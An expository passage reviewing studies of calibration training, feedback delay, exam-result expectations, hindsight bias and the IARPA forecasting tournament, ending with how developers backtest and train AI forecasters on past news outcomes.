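Stone and Opel write that most medical programmes teach the signs of illness but give little guidance on turning that knowledge into probabilities, whereas meteorologists practise both kinds of skill. If the lecture's effect carries over to the clinic, a medical student who learns a new sign of pneumonia could become both better at spotting the disease and more overconfident.

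### When outcomes are enough

Seeing outcomes sometimes helps even without a tally. Niu and Harvey gave people ten years of inflation figures for each of a series of unnamed countries. For each country, participants forecast the next year's rate and stated the probability that their forecast would fall within 20% of the true figure. The data ended in 2019, so the researchers could immediately reveal outcomes that normally take a year to arrive. Half the participants saw the true figure after each of the first ten countries, and nobody saw it for the last ten.

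In the first half, people who got feedback were overconfident by 24 points and those who didn't by 29, a difference that chance could explain. In the second half, the figures were 24 and 38. So feedback kept overconfidence from growing rather than reducing it. People who never saw an outcome became more confident with practice, although their forecasts got no better. The advantage remained after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something rather than just trying harder while someone checked their work.

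Niu and Harvey then varied the amount of feedback in a second experiment with 388 people. Some saw an outcome after every country, some after every second or fifth country, and some never. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about five points, and seeing two outcomes helped as much as seeing ten. The effect is small, and it reached statistical significance only when the researchers pooled all the feedback groups and compared them with the groups that had none. People who received feedback were still poorly calibrated, with an average Brier score of around 0.3, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

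Some participants received averages instead of single outcomes, and they were about five points *more* overconfident. The averages described errors in the inflation forecasts ("you overestimated by 0.52% on average") but not whether people had been too sure of them, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the football experiment. Niu and Harvey suspect that people expected the averages to improve their forecasts more than the averages actually did.

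Single outcomes helped here but did little for the football forecasters. A possible explanation comes from Niu and Harvey's review of earlier experiments, which found that outcomes tend to reduce miscalibration when all the questions concern the same thing. Winman and Juslin, for example, asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right had lost their overconfidence by the fourth block of 40 questions, while those who got no feedback stayed overconfident. Keren found no such improvement on general-knowledge questions that were unrelated to each other.

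This seems plausible. If I get several questions about Swedish deaths wrong, I learn that I don't know much about Swedish deaths, but if I get a question about the spleen wrong, I learn little about how far to trust myself on Magna Carta. The cases the Dutch residents diagnosed were similarly mixed. A summary avoids this problem by pooling the questions, so it can show that someone is too sure in general even if they aren't too sure about any particular subject.

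But the football games were also related, and outcomes had little effect there. Stone and Opel suggest more generally that outcomes help to the extent that they show people how well they are doing overall. In one of their examples, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. Stankov and Crawford, however, found that giving people the answers to a vocabulary test raised overconfidence, presumably because they felt they were doing well.

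The rule also explains why extra feedback added nothing in the inflation experiments. People expected about half of their forecasts to fall within 20% of the truth, but only about a quarter did. An error that large shows up after a few outcomes, much as five patients were enough to cast doubt on an 88% chance of pneumonia. A football forecaster who says 70% and is right 65% of the time would have to keep count of far more outcomes to notice the error.

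*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports the result that fits least well with the others. In two experiments, 610 and 871 participants judged which of two cities had the larger population and said how sure they were. One group received no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether they had been right, and after each block what percentage they had answered correctly. A third group also received a score for each answer that took their confidence into account, and learned after each block whether they had been over- or underconfident overall. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

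The questions were closely related, and the third group had both immediate outcomes and a summary of the right quantity. Martin and Mandel point out that the methods that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced facilitator. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff discussed the results with every participant, and Stone and Opel's experimenter told students what to change and made them repeat it. So part of the benefit we attribute to feedback may come from a person explaining what it means. This can't be the whole explanation, since Niu and Harvey's participants also worked alone online, but their error was so large that perhaps nobody needed to explain it.

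Most of the other experiments are much smaller than these. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained 24 people across their two experiments, and Stone and Opel had 25 to 30 in each group. Journals are more likely to publish small experiments that find an effect than small ones that don't, so the typical benefit of calibration training is probably smaller than the older papers suggest.

### Better self-knowledge or less confidence

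Most untrained people are overconfident, so a course that persuaded everyone to lower their stated confidence would improve calibration on most tests, even if it didn't teach anyone to recognise when they are likely to be wrong.

Imagine a person who answers 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones. She gets 60% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones right, but she says 75% to everything. Her summary shows 75% confidence and 70% accuracy, so she starts to say 70%. On the same mixture of questions she is now perfectly calibrated. On other mixtures her confidence is still wrong:

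| Next test | Right | Overconfidence if she says 75% | Overconfidence if she says 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half hard, half easy | 70% | 5 points | 0 |
| Hard only | 60% | 15 points | 10 points |
| Easy only | 80% | −5 points | −10 points |

The training has made her worse calibrated on easy tests. If she had learned to recognise hard questions, she would say 60% on those and 80% on the rest, and be calibrated on all three tests.

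Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up suggests that their trained participants were rather like her. Three months to a year after the training, 15 of them answered 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates, as did 12 untrained people and eight "experts", researchers and assistants familiar with the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

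| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in points | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Share of answers called 100% certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row shows the rise in average confidence from hard questions to easy ones, divided by the rise in the share correct. A person who adjusted fully to difficulty would score 1. The trained group made far fewer false claims of certainty than the untrained group, but it was no more sensitive to difficulty.

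Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that their trained participants would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test on which they got about 63% right. For the untrained group, the figure was about 78%. The last round of training had been nearly as hard as the trained group's estimated level, with 67% right. They wrote that the trained group may simply have been lucky to get a test about as hard as its training. That would also help explain why the benefits of training transferred to some tasks and not to others. The comparison between the groups calls for a little caution, because the untrained people came from a job listing and only 16 of the 24 trained ones agreed to return.

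The experts were all underconfident. Staff at a similar institute, who knew nothing about calibration, had been severely overconfident in an earlier test, so the experts had probably overcorrected after reading about other people's mistakes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found this moderately encouraging and offered to score the first 40 readers who thought they could now do better. Someone whose own outcomes are years away can study other people's records in the meantime, but these show only which way most people err, and her own errors may be different.

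Kelly and Mandel found a similar shift among their 70 intelligence analysts. The commercial course takes three to four hours and includes six tests, each followed by the correct answers and a summary of the analyst's performance. It also teaches a technique called the equivalent bet. An analyst who says she is 80% sure imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise her number. She adjusts it until she has no preference.

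Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They started out overconfident about the ranges, which were too narrow, and underconfident about the true-or-false questions. After the course, their ranges were much better, but they were even more underconfident about the true-or-false questions. An analyst who improved a lot on one task was no more likely than anyone else to improve on the other.

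As with Baruch, the average is misleading. Average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 points to one because the remaining errors on the two tasks cancelled each other out.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence. The course's content may partly explain this. The equivalent bet can raise or lower a person's confidence, but the course also tells people that they are probably overconfident, and teaches them to start with extremely wide ranges and to assume that each answer is wrong before looking for reasons why. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change might have come from taking the test twice, though it's hard to see why repetition alone would make people so much better at one task and worse at the other.

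Stone and Opel's data show the same thing. Students who had seen their calibration graphs rarely answered 0% or 100% afterwards, while those were the most common answers in the other groups. Any given probability was only slightly better calibrated when it came from a trained student than when it came from anyone else. The trained students were less overconfident mainly because they chose the worst-calibrated probabilities less often. Kelly and Mandel also cite a training programme in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that improved calibration by lowering confidence.

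In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004), people looked at a series of past values and gave a range that should contain the next one with a certain probability. Some series were noisier than others. People were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback, without making every range enormous. They seem to have learned to judge how noisy each series was, which should lead them to give wider ranges for noisier series.

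Whether feedback teaches people to judge difficulty probably depends on the task. Noise is visible in a series of past values, so a forecaster who learns to look for it can use it on the next series. Hard general-knowledge questions have no such obvious sign. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that a person would have to think something like "I'm fairly sure, but this looks like the sort of question people get wrong", and they admitted that they didn't consciously do this themselves. Even with visible data, people don't always learn to judge difficulty. Niu and Harvey's participants also worked from past values, and feedback lowered their confidence about as much for easy countries as for hard ones.

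### Whether faster feedback teaches faster

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that calibration training should give people a score within seconds. He designed scoring rules for an app in which users answer thousands of practice questions. Users gain points for right answers and lose points for wrong ones, more of each the surer they are, and none at 50%. He wanted users to understand each score at a glance, because he thinks a quick reward or punishment may engage basic learning processes that can't operate over long delays.

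Greenberg's evidence comes from animals. A dog that gets its reward an hour after sitting down may never connect the two, and even five minutes may be too long. He extends this to forecasters only as speculation, and he accepts that people can learn from long-delayed feedback.

The analogy is imperfect because the dog has to work out which of the many things it did in the last hour earned the reward, while a forecaster who has written down "80%" has a record that connects the judgement with its outcome, however long she waits. A single quick outcome can also mislead her. If she is right to say 80%, she will still lose points about one time in five, and if she reacted to each loss as the dog reacts to punishment, she would keep lowering numbers that were right.

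Experiments on movement also give some reason for doubt, although moving an arm to a target is rather different from stating a probability. Niu and Harvey describe one by Schmidt and colleagues, in which people practised a positioning task and learned about their errors either after every attempt or in a summary after every five, ten or 15 attempts. Those with less frequent feedback did worse during practice but better once all feedback had stopped. One explanation is that they had to put more effort into the task when nobody was correcting them.

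The calibration experiments don't settle the matter, because they differ in much more than speed:

| Experiment | Feedback | Wait | Effect on calibration or overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson and Önkal | Calibration summary | Until the next weekly session | Improvement in one step |
| Benson and Önkal | List of outcomes | Until the next weekly session | Very little |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | Summary, with discussion | Until the end of 200 answers | Large improvement |
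| Stone and Opel | Graph, with advice | Until the end of 100 slides | Less overconfidence |
| Niu and Harvey | Single outcomes | Seconds | Slightly less overconfidence |
| Martin and Mandel | Single outcomes, scores and summaries | None for outcomes, until the end of a block for summaries | No improvement |

The longest wait produced a clear improvement and the most immediate feedback produced none, but this doesn't show that waiting helps, because people who waited for a summary also got a better kind of feedback and often someone to explain it. Niu and Harvey's second experiment comes closest to separating these factors, but people who got feedback after every fifth country received fewer reports, or averages in place of single outcomes, rather than the same reports later. Martin and Mandel used the scoring rule that Greenberg proposed, so their result counts against the idea that immediate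 scores are enough. No group received those scores late, so the result doesn't show whether they would have worked less well after a delay.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to get the same calibration feedback sooner or later, which a test of Greenberg's claim requires, so his claim remains a conjecture. To test it, researchers could give everyone the same questions, then randomly assign people to receive their summaries the same day, a month later, or not at all. Those who received summaries would take a second test at the same interval afterward, and the group without summaries would show how much people improve on their own. The standard deviation of overconfidence among Niu and Harvey's participants was about 22 points. With a similar spread, the experiment would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

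Delayed outcomes would postpone a summary even if they did not make it less effective. The laboratory results suggest that people learn mostly from the first summary or two, so a forecaster whose outcomes take five years would keep her original error for those years and the time it takes to collect enough forecasts. She might then correct it quickly, but the correction seems to depend on how hard the questions are, and it transfers poorly to different tasks. If she changed jobs, or if her field became harder to predict, she could need a new summary and have to wait another five years for it.

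## Students waiting for exam results

How long people must wait for an outcome also affects their confidence. Students tend to expect a better mark when the result is weeks away than when they are about to get it, so the same student can look too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on when someone asks her.

In most of these studies, students predict a mark without giving a probability. A student who predicts 80 and gets 70 was too optimistic, but that isn't quite overconfidence, because she never said how sure she was of the 80. If she thought she had only an even chance of reaching 80, missing it is hardly any evidence of miscalibration.

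### Confidence before an exam

*The effect of temporal perspective on subjective confidence* (Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec, 1993) found that people become less sure of doing well as a task gets closer. *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence* reports the same decline for a real midterm exam between the first day of class and exam day, three and a half weeks later.

James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez (1996) asked students to predict their score on the same exam four times. *Forsaking Optimism* (Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, 2006) describes the results. About a month before the exam, students predicted higher scores than they went on to get. Their predictions were realistic after the exam and again when the professor arrived with the grades. In the last moments, as the professor called out names and returned the papers, they predicted significantly lower scores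 than they had earned.

Students also estimated the starting salary of their first job. *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (University of Florida, 1996) reports that only final-year students who were looking for work became less optimistic as graduation approached.

Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, randomly assigned 227 psychology students to different times and tasks. Students asked 28 days before an exam rated their chance of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale, while others asked a few minutes before it rated theirs at 7.0. The difference is large, at nearly 0.9 of a standard deviation, but these two groups had only about a dozen students each, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.3 points.

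These studies don't establish that the wait itself matters, because in the last month before an exam students also find out how hard the material is and how little they have studied. They learn more by sitting the exam. In *Grade prediction in the middle east*, weaker students overestimated their marks before the exam and sensibly lowered their predictions afterwards. Good students were fairly accurate before the exam but too pessimistic afterwards.

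Shepperd, Grace and colleagues (2005), in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*, avoided this problem by varying the wait after the test was over. They gave 108 students a 40-question test of verbal reasoning and told them that it predicted academic and career success. Some students expected their scores by post in three days. Before writing down a prediction, others heard that a marker was unexpectedly free and saw a sealed envelope that supposedly contained their score.

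The students who expected to wait three days predicted higher scores than they had earned, while those with an envelope in front of them did not. Actual scores averaged about 25 and didn't differ between the groups. Neither group had learned anything more about how the test had gone, so the difference in expected wait was enough to change their predictions.

### When the wait changes the mark as well

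Keri Kettle and Gerald Häubl (2010) studied students on a course that required a four-minute talk. Before the talk, they told each student how long the wait for a mark would be, which gave the student time to react. About ten classmates rated each talk from 0 to 10, and the average rating was the speaker's mark.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Motivation by Anticipation*, students received an invitation to the study one, eight or 15 days before their talk. Kettle and Häubl randomly assigned those who accepted to a feedback delay of zero to 17 days, told them when they would get their mark, and asked them to predict that mark. *Time* reports that 271 of the 501 students on the course took part, in five groups with different delays.

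Students who expected their mark the same day finished at the 60th percentile on average, and those who expected to wait 17 days finished at the 40th. If the marks followed a bell curve, that is a difference of roughly half to three quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for simply telling students a date. But students who expected a quick result predicted lower marks than those who expected a slow one.

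Anyone who measures overestimation by subtracting the actual mark from the predicted one will therefore pick up two effects at once. The actual percentiles below are from the experiment, and the predictions are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Expected wait | Predicted percentile (invented) | Actual percentile | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 17 days | 60 | 40 | 20 |

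The overestimate differs by 30 points between the groups. Ten of those points come from what students predicted and 20 from how well they spoke. Expecting quick feedback had mostly made students better at giving talks, but a researcher who saw only the last column could easily conclude that it had made them much more modest.

Expecting marks sooner did not make students better at predicting them. According to National Geographic's *Quicker feedback for better performance* (2010), students who expected their marks within the day grossly underestimated them, while those who faced a longer wait greatly overestimated theirs.

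Kettle and Häubl think that expecting an early result makes the threat of disappointment more vivid, so people work harder to avoid it. In defensive pessimism, a deliberate version of this, a student predicts disaster and then uses her anxiety to prevent it. Her low prediction may be a fair estimate of how she would have done without the extra work, but it will still look wrong when compared with her actual result.

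The 230 students who didn't take part averaged the 50th percentile regardless of when they spoke. This fits the idea that a short wait raised marks and a long one lowered them. But Time reports that these students had declined to join, so they may have differed from those who accepted. Random assignment supports only the comparison among the 271 who accepted. National Geographic also points out that this was a single experiment, and it would be good to see the effect on marks repeated in a different setting.

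Kettle and Häubl's students made their predictions before they got their results, so the differences can't be due to learning from outcomes. This complicates comparisons between professions. If weather forecasters were less overconfident than people who forecast ten years ahead, part of the reason might be that weather forecasters expect their forecasts to be checked the next day, even if neither group had learned anything from its record.

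### Explanations for the fall in confidence

Shepperd and his colleagues favour bracing, the idea that people lower their expectations because bad news hurts more when it comes as a surprise. While preparing the 2005 paper, they asked 136 students whether they had ever lowered a prediction as the professor handed back exams. Of the 96 who gave a usable reason, 37% said they wanted to avoid disappointment, 26% mentioned anxiety or insecurity, and only 11% said they had learned something new. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are suggestive at best.

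Two experiments reviewed by Carroll and colleagues are more convincing, because the participants knew the right answer. In the first, students heard that 20% of students tested positive for a medical condition that the researchers had made up. Those who expected to be tested put their own chance significantly above 20%, and their estimates rose as time passed. The estimates of those who didn't expect a test did not rise. Students were pessimistic only when the condition had severe consequences.

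In the second study, students heard that a billing error had affected 25% of them. When the error meant a $78 bill, students who were short of money were more likely than others to expect one. When it meant a refund, both groups put their chances at around 25%. This difference makes more sense if students were preparing for a loss than if they were correcting a general optimism, which should have made the poorer students more doubtful about the refund too.

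Another explanation is that people mistake their nerves for doubt. *What, Me Worry?* (Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues, 1998) tested this by telling people they were listening to "subliminal noise". Those who could blame the noise for their nerves were more confident about an upcoming task than those who couldn't.

Shepperd and colleagues ran a similar test with coffee. Every student in the envelope experiment had drunk decaf, but the experimenter told half of them that it was strongly caffeinated and might make them jittery. These students stayed optimistic even with the envelope in front of them, so misinterpreted nerves seem to explain some of the pessimism. But if nerves caused the pessimism, students about to open an envelope should have been more anxious than those who had three days to wait, and the two groups' answers to an anxiety questionnaire did not differ significantly. Perhaps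 the questionnaire wasn't sensitive enough. The coffee result also doesn't rule out bracing, since the prospect of disappointment could cause the nerves.

Accountability would also make people more careful, since they don't want to make boasts that someone is about to check. This probably matters in ordinary life, but it doesn't easily explain the envelope experiment. The experimenter told students that for privacy reasons he wasn't allowed to see their scores, so they had little reason to fear looking foolish in front of him.

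People may think about distant events in abstract terms ("I'm good at psychology") and about near ones in concrete detail ("I never finished chapter six"). Sanna and Schwarz showed that such thoughts can change confidence even when the time left before an exam stays the same. Twenty-eight days before the exam, students who listed three ways they might fail were about as doubtful as students minutes away from it. Students who listed three ways to succeed minutes before the exam were as confident as students a month away. Listing 12 ways to fail raised confidence, apparently because students found it hard to think of so many and took that as a good sign.

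This could well explain much of the decline before an exam. It explains the envelope experiment less well, because the test was over and equally fresh in everyone's mind. Bracing seems to best explain the last-minute drop, while new information and more concrete thinking probably explain more of the decline in the weeks before.

### What students compare the result with

To learn from a mark, a student has to compare it with what she expected. If she predicted 85 a month ago, lowered this to 76 as the teacher handed back the papers, and got 75, she can feel she was nearly right. Her last prediction was off by only one point, although her original prediction was off by ten.

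*The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* found that the expectations of 625 students waiting for exam grades often drifted, usually downwards. The drift briefly made a disappointing grade less upsetting, but it also made students worse at learning from that grade how to predict later ones.

Once students know their results, they can also remember their prediction errors as smaller than they were. Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on this kind of hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some groups which ending was true, naming a different one to each group, and told another group nothing about the outcome. People who were told an ending tended to judge that it had been more likely than people who were told none did. The effect remained even when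 he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Fischhoff and Beyth later asked them to recall those probabilities. Students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The distortion was greater after three to six months than after two weeks, which is a direct reason to worry about long delays.

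Sanna and Schwarz found a similar pattern with grades. Students who felt they had done well said they would have rated their chance of success at 9.5, and those who felt they had done badly said 6.6. Other students, asked a month before the exam, had given 8.2. This comparison is less clean than Fischhoff and Beyth's because the successful students were probably better students and may really have been more confident beforehand. The stronger evidence is that successful students who had just listed three ways they might have failed gave only 6.7, while those who had listed three reasons for their success gave 9.2. This suggests that they were constructing an answer on the spot rather than remembering one.

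Hindsight can make forecasters remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance to each of 100 events, of which 70 happened, has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If she later recalls giving 95% to the events that happened and 70% to those that didn't, her remembered forecasts score 0.15. She still has 30 failures, but they no longer seem very surprising because she remembers having doubts about them.

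The remedy is to write the forecast down before the outcome is known. Dating it also helps, because a forecaster who keeps only her last prediction may have lowered it in the final minutes before the result. A written forecast doesn't stop her from explaining away a miss, as experts often do with long-range forecasts, but she can't claim to have said 70% if she wrote 90%.

### Bad news that fades

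People may also forget the feedback. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), the economist Florian Zimmermann describes an experiment in Bonn. Participants took an intelligence test and estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of ten. He then told them whether they had beaten each of three other members of their group. Some gave a new estimate immediately, and others a month later.

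Good news raised people's estimates and bad news lowered them, but after a month the effect of good news persisted while that of bad news had largely worn off. People also recalled bad news less well than good. Paying them for accurate beliefs reduced the problem, so they can't have forgotten the bad news entirely.

The delay in this experiment came after the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the feedback itself is late. It does suggest that prompt feedback may not be enough if the next judgement comes much later. A student who learns in October that she was too optimistic may be too optimistic again by the November exam. That might help explain the overconfidence reported in *Even after thirteen class exams, students are still overconfident* (2016), which examines whether students make too little use of what they know about their earlier results. Like the laboratory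 answers about Swedish deaths, thirteen marks on the same course are clear, related outcomes, but they arrive further apart, so students have more time to forget the bad ones.

### Exam marks and public events

Several research groups have found that confidence falls before an exam or its result, and researchers have observed hindsight bias in political forecasts, medical diagnoses and labour disputes as well as in exams. There is much less evidence for the effect on marks that Kettle and Häubl reported.

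Hindsight bias should affect a forecaster of wars or elections just as it affects a student, since Fischhoff and Beyth found it with that kind of event. Forecasters probably brace for bad news less than students do. A student is waiting for a judgment of her own performance, on a known date, and can no longer change the result. Carroll and colleagues say people lower their expectations most under these conditions, particularly if a bad result would have serious consequences. Someone who gives a 30% chance to a coup in a distant country has little to dread from either outcome and may not know when she will find out. She also can't make the coup less likely by working harder, so the wait should affect only her forecast.

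A forecast about one's own work is more like a student's prediction of an exam result. An engineer who predicts how well her team's new AI model will do in next week's evaluation has a reputation at stake and still has time to improve the model, as Kettle and Häubl's students could improve their talks. If she is less optimistic about the evaluation than about the model's performance over the next five years, that may be because the evaluation results are coming so soon rather than because she has better evidence about them.

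## Forecasting tournaments whose questions settle within months

Laboratory training in calibration usually lasts hours or weeks. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a multi-year forecasting tournament on world events. Five research groups each recruited forecasters and sent IARPA daily probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, did so much better than the other four groups that IARPA stopped funding those four after two years.

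*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses the project's first three years. The data include 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The project recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. They weren't specialists in the topics, but nearly two thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate. Most spent several hours a week on their forecasts for $150 or $250 a year.

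IARPA wrote the questions, such as "Will the United Nations General Assembly recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011?" It wanted questions with unambiguous answers that would generally arrive within a year, and it avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, which is slow compared with rain forecasts but fast for political ones. Because IARPA screened out both slow and unclear questions, the tournament can't show which kind does more harm.

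After each question closed, the project calculated a Brier score for every day's forecast. Forecasters got an average score once ten questions had closed, and an updated average after each further question closed. Leaderboards ranked the forecasters.

The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training advised people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. It warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a short quiz on which people rated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been.

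| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Confidence here means the probability a person gave to the outcome she considered most likely. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding. Across all forecasts, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2.1 points, although the paper's abstract puts the figure at 3%. Even untrained people working alone were less overconfident than the nine points typical of earlier research. Training mainly lowered confidence, while teams mainly raised accuracy. The benefit of training is statistically clear among people working alone, but the effect of teams on overconfidence among untrained people could be due to chance.

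The forecasters were most overconfident when they claimed to be certain. They claimed certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

### Whether the forecasters learned from their outcomes

The forecasters were well calibrated from the start. In the first month of the first year, before most of them could have learned much from their scores, their average confidence was 59% and their accuracy was 57%. In the last month of the third year the gap was 0.3 points, but accuracy had risen to 76%, which suggests that the questions were easier by then, and easy questions tend to produce less overconfidence.

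A fairer test is to compare people with different amounts of experience. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration between forecasters in their first, second and third years. Their results section reports that calibration improved between the beginning and end of a tournament year, but their discussion says they found no evidence of such improvement.

Scores and leaderboard places could still teach these forecasters whether they were doing better than other people, but hardly whether to say 61% instead of 65%. Untrained forecasters working alone were overconfident by about four points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the 90% forecaster, detecting a gap that small takes roughly 800 settled questions, and the average participant forecast 65 questions. The error was also hard to see in the scores, because a four-point gap adds less than 0.002 to an expected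 Brier score.

About one in six claims of certainty turned out to be false. These errors are harder to excuse because a single miss refutes a claim of certainty. Nevertheless, the calibration curves of third-year forecasters look much like those of beginners.

Drop-out doesn't easily explain the lack of improvement. If the worst forecasters had left, the veterans should have looked better than the beginners even if nobody had learned anything. But Moore and colleagues left out the "superforecasters", the top performers whom the project placed in a separate group from the second year. Removing the best veterans could hide a real improvement, which weakens the finding that experience made no difference.

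Selection may explain part of the good calibration at the start. The project's recruits had volunteered to do hours of unglamorous research, though age and education predicted performance only weakly. They could also choose their questions, whereas participants in a laboratory have to answer every question they are given. A person working alone who skipped a question received the median score of her group, so she could expect to improve her score by skipping questions on which she thought she would do worse than the median.

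Learning about a question is different from learning about one's own calibration. The average participant made about 173 forecasts on her 65 questions, so she updated most of them at least once. Accuracy and confidence rose together as a question's closing date approached, and the gap between them stayed small. Someone who raises her forecast from 60% to 90% because the votes are coming in has learned about the election, but she may have learned nothing about whether her 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time.

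Updating also makes the paper's comparison with weather forecasters harder to interpret. Its forecasters' average Brier score in the last week of each question was 0.14, close to the 0.13 of the weather forecasters Murphy and Winkler had studied, but many political questions are nearly settled by then. Similar Brier scores also don't establish similar calibration. The calibration curves are better evidence. They lie close to the ideal even for forecasts made early in a question's life, except for extreme forecasts, which were least reliable when people made them early.

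The effect of training is the best-supported result, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. People took the course before making any forecasts, and its benefit lasted for the rest of the nine-month tournament year. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scores helped preserve it, but they couldn't test this because every participant received scores.

Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy in the tournament's first two years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) covered four years of the tournament and found that training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Practice made a largely separate contribution. This is consistent with the finding on experience, because a person can get better at finding relevant news, and so at telling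 likely events from unlikely ones, without becoming better calibrated. People also chose how much to practise, so those who practised most may have been better forecasters anyway.

These forecasters were well calibrated even though their outcomes took months to arrive. But they were nearly as well calibrated before the outcomes arrived, and all groups received their scores at the same time. The tournament therefore shows that people can make good probability judgements about politics without fast feedback, but it provides much less evidence on how these forecasters would have corrected a serious error.

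### Training AI forecasters on past events

Developers can backtest an AI forecaster on settled events because a language model learns most of what it knows from text that ends at a certain date. They can give it news from shortly after that date, ask it to forecast what happened next, and check its forecasts immediately. People can't be tested this way on last year's election if they already know who won. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes how startups rerun their systems on the same past questions to see how different instructions would have changed the forecasts.

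Developers can also use past outcomes to train the model itself. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their method has five steps:

1. They choose a date and collect only news articles published by then, leaving out any article whose date is missing or unclear.
2. They generate a yes-or-no question from those articles about something that should settle within days or weeks.
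3. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, searches later news to determine whether the event happened. It has no access to the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues discard questions it can't settle with high confidence.
4. Qwen3-32B receives the question and the older articles, and produces four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability.
5. Each probability p earns a score of ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. The training program subtracts the average of the four scores, then adjusts the model so that reasoning with an above-average score becomes more likely and the rest less likely.

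An example shows how this can teach calibration. Suppose the four probabilities for an event are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Their scores, after subtracting the average, are:

| Probability | If the event happens | If it does not | Average if such events happen 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

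If the event happens, the 90% forecast earns the highest reward, even though 70% was the correct probability. A single outcome therefore can't train the model to forecast 70%. But the 90% forecast loses so much reward when an event doesn't happen that the 70% forecast earns more over many similar events. Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 events in batches of 32, so one pass took 160 adjustments to the model.

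They then tested the model on questions about later events, 500 generated in the same way and 293 written by people for Metaculus. They measured calibration using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies across ten bands of forecasts.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier score | Generated: calibration error |
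|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, several forecasts combined | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Before training, the model's probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on the Metaculus questions, and its Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. Training halved the calibration error. Combining several forecasts from the untrained model didn't reduce the error, presumably because the forecasts shared the same bias.

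Some of the remaining error is due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have some gap in each band. If her forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, her calibration error would average about 0.06 on 293 questions and 0.04 on 500. So on the generated questions, the trained model's error is close to the smallest the test can detect.

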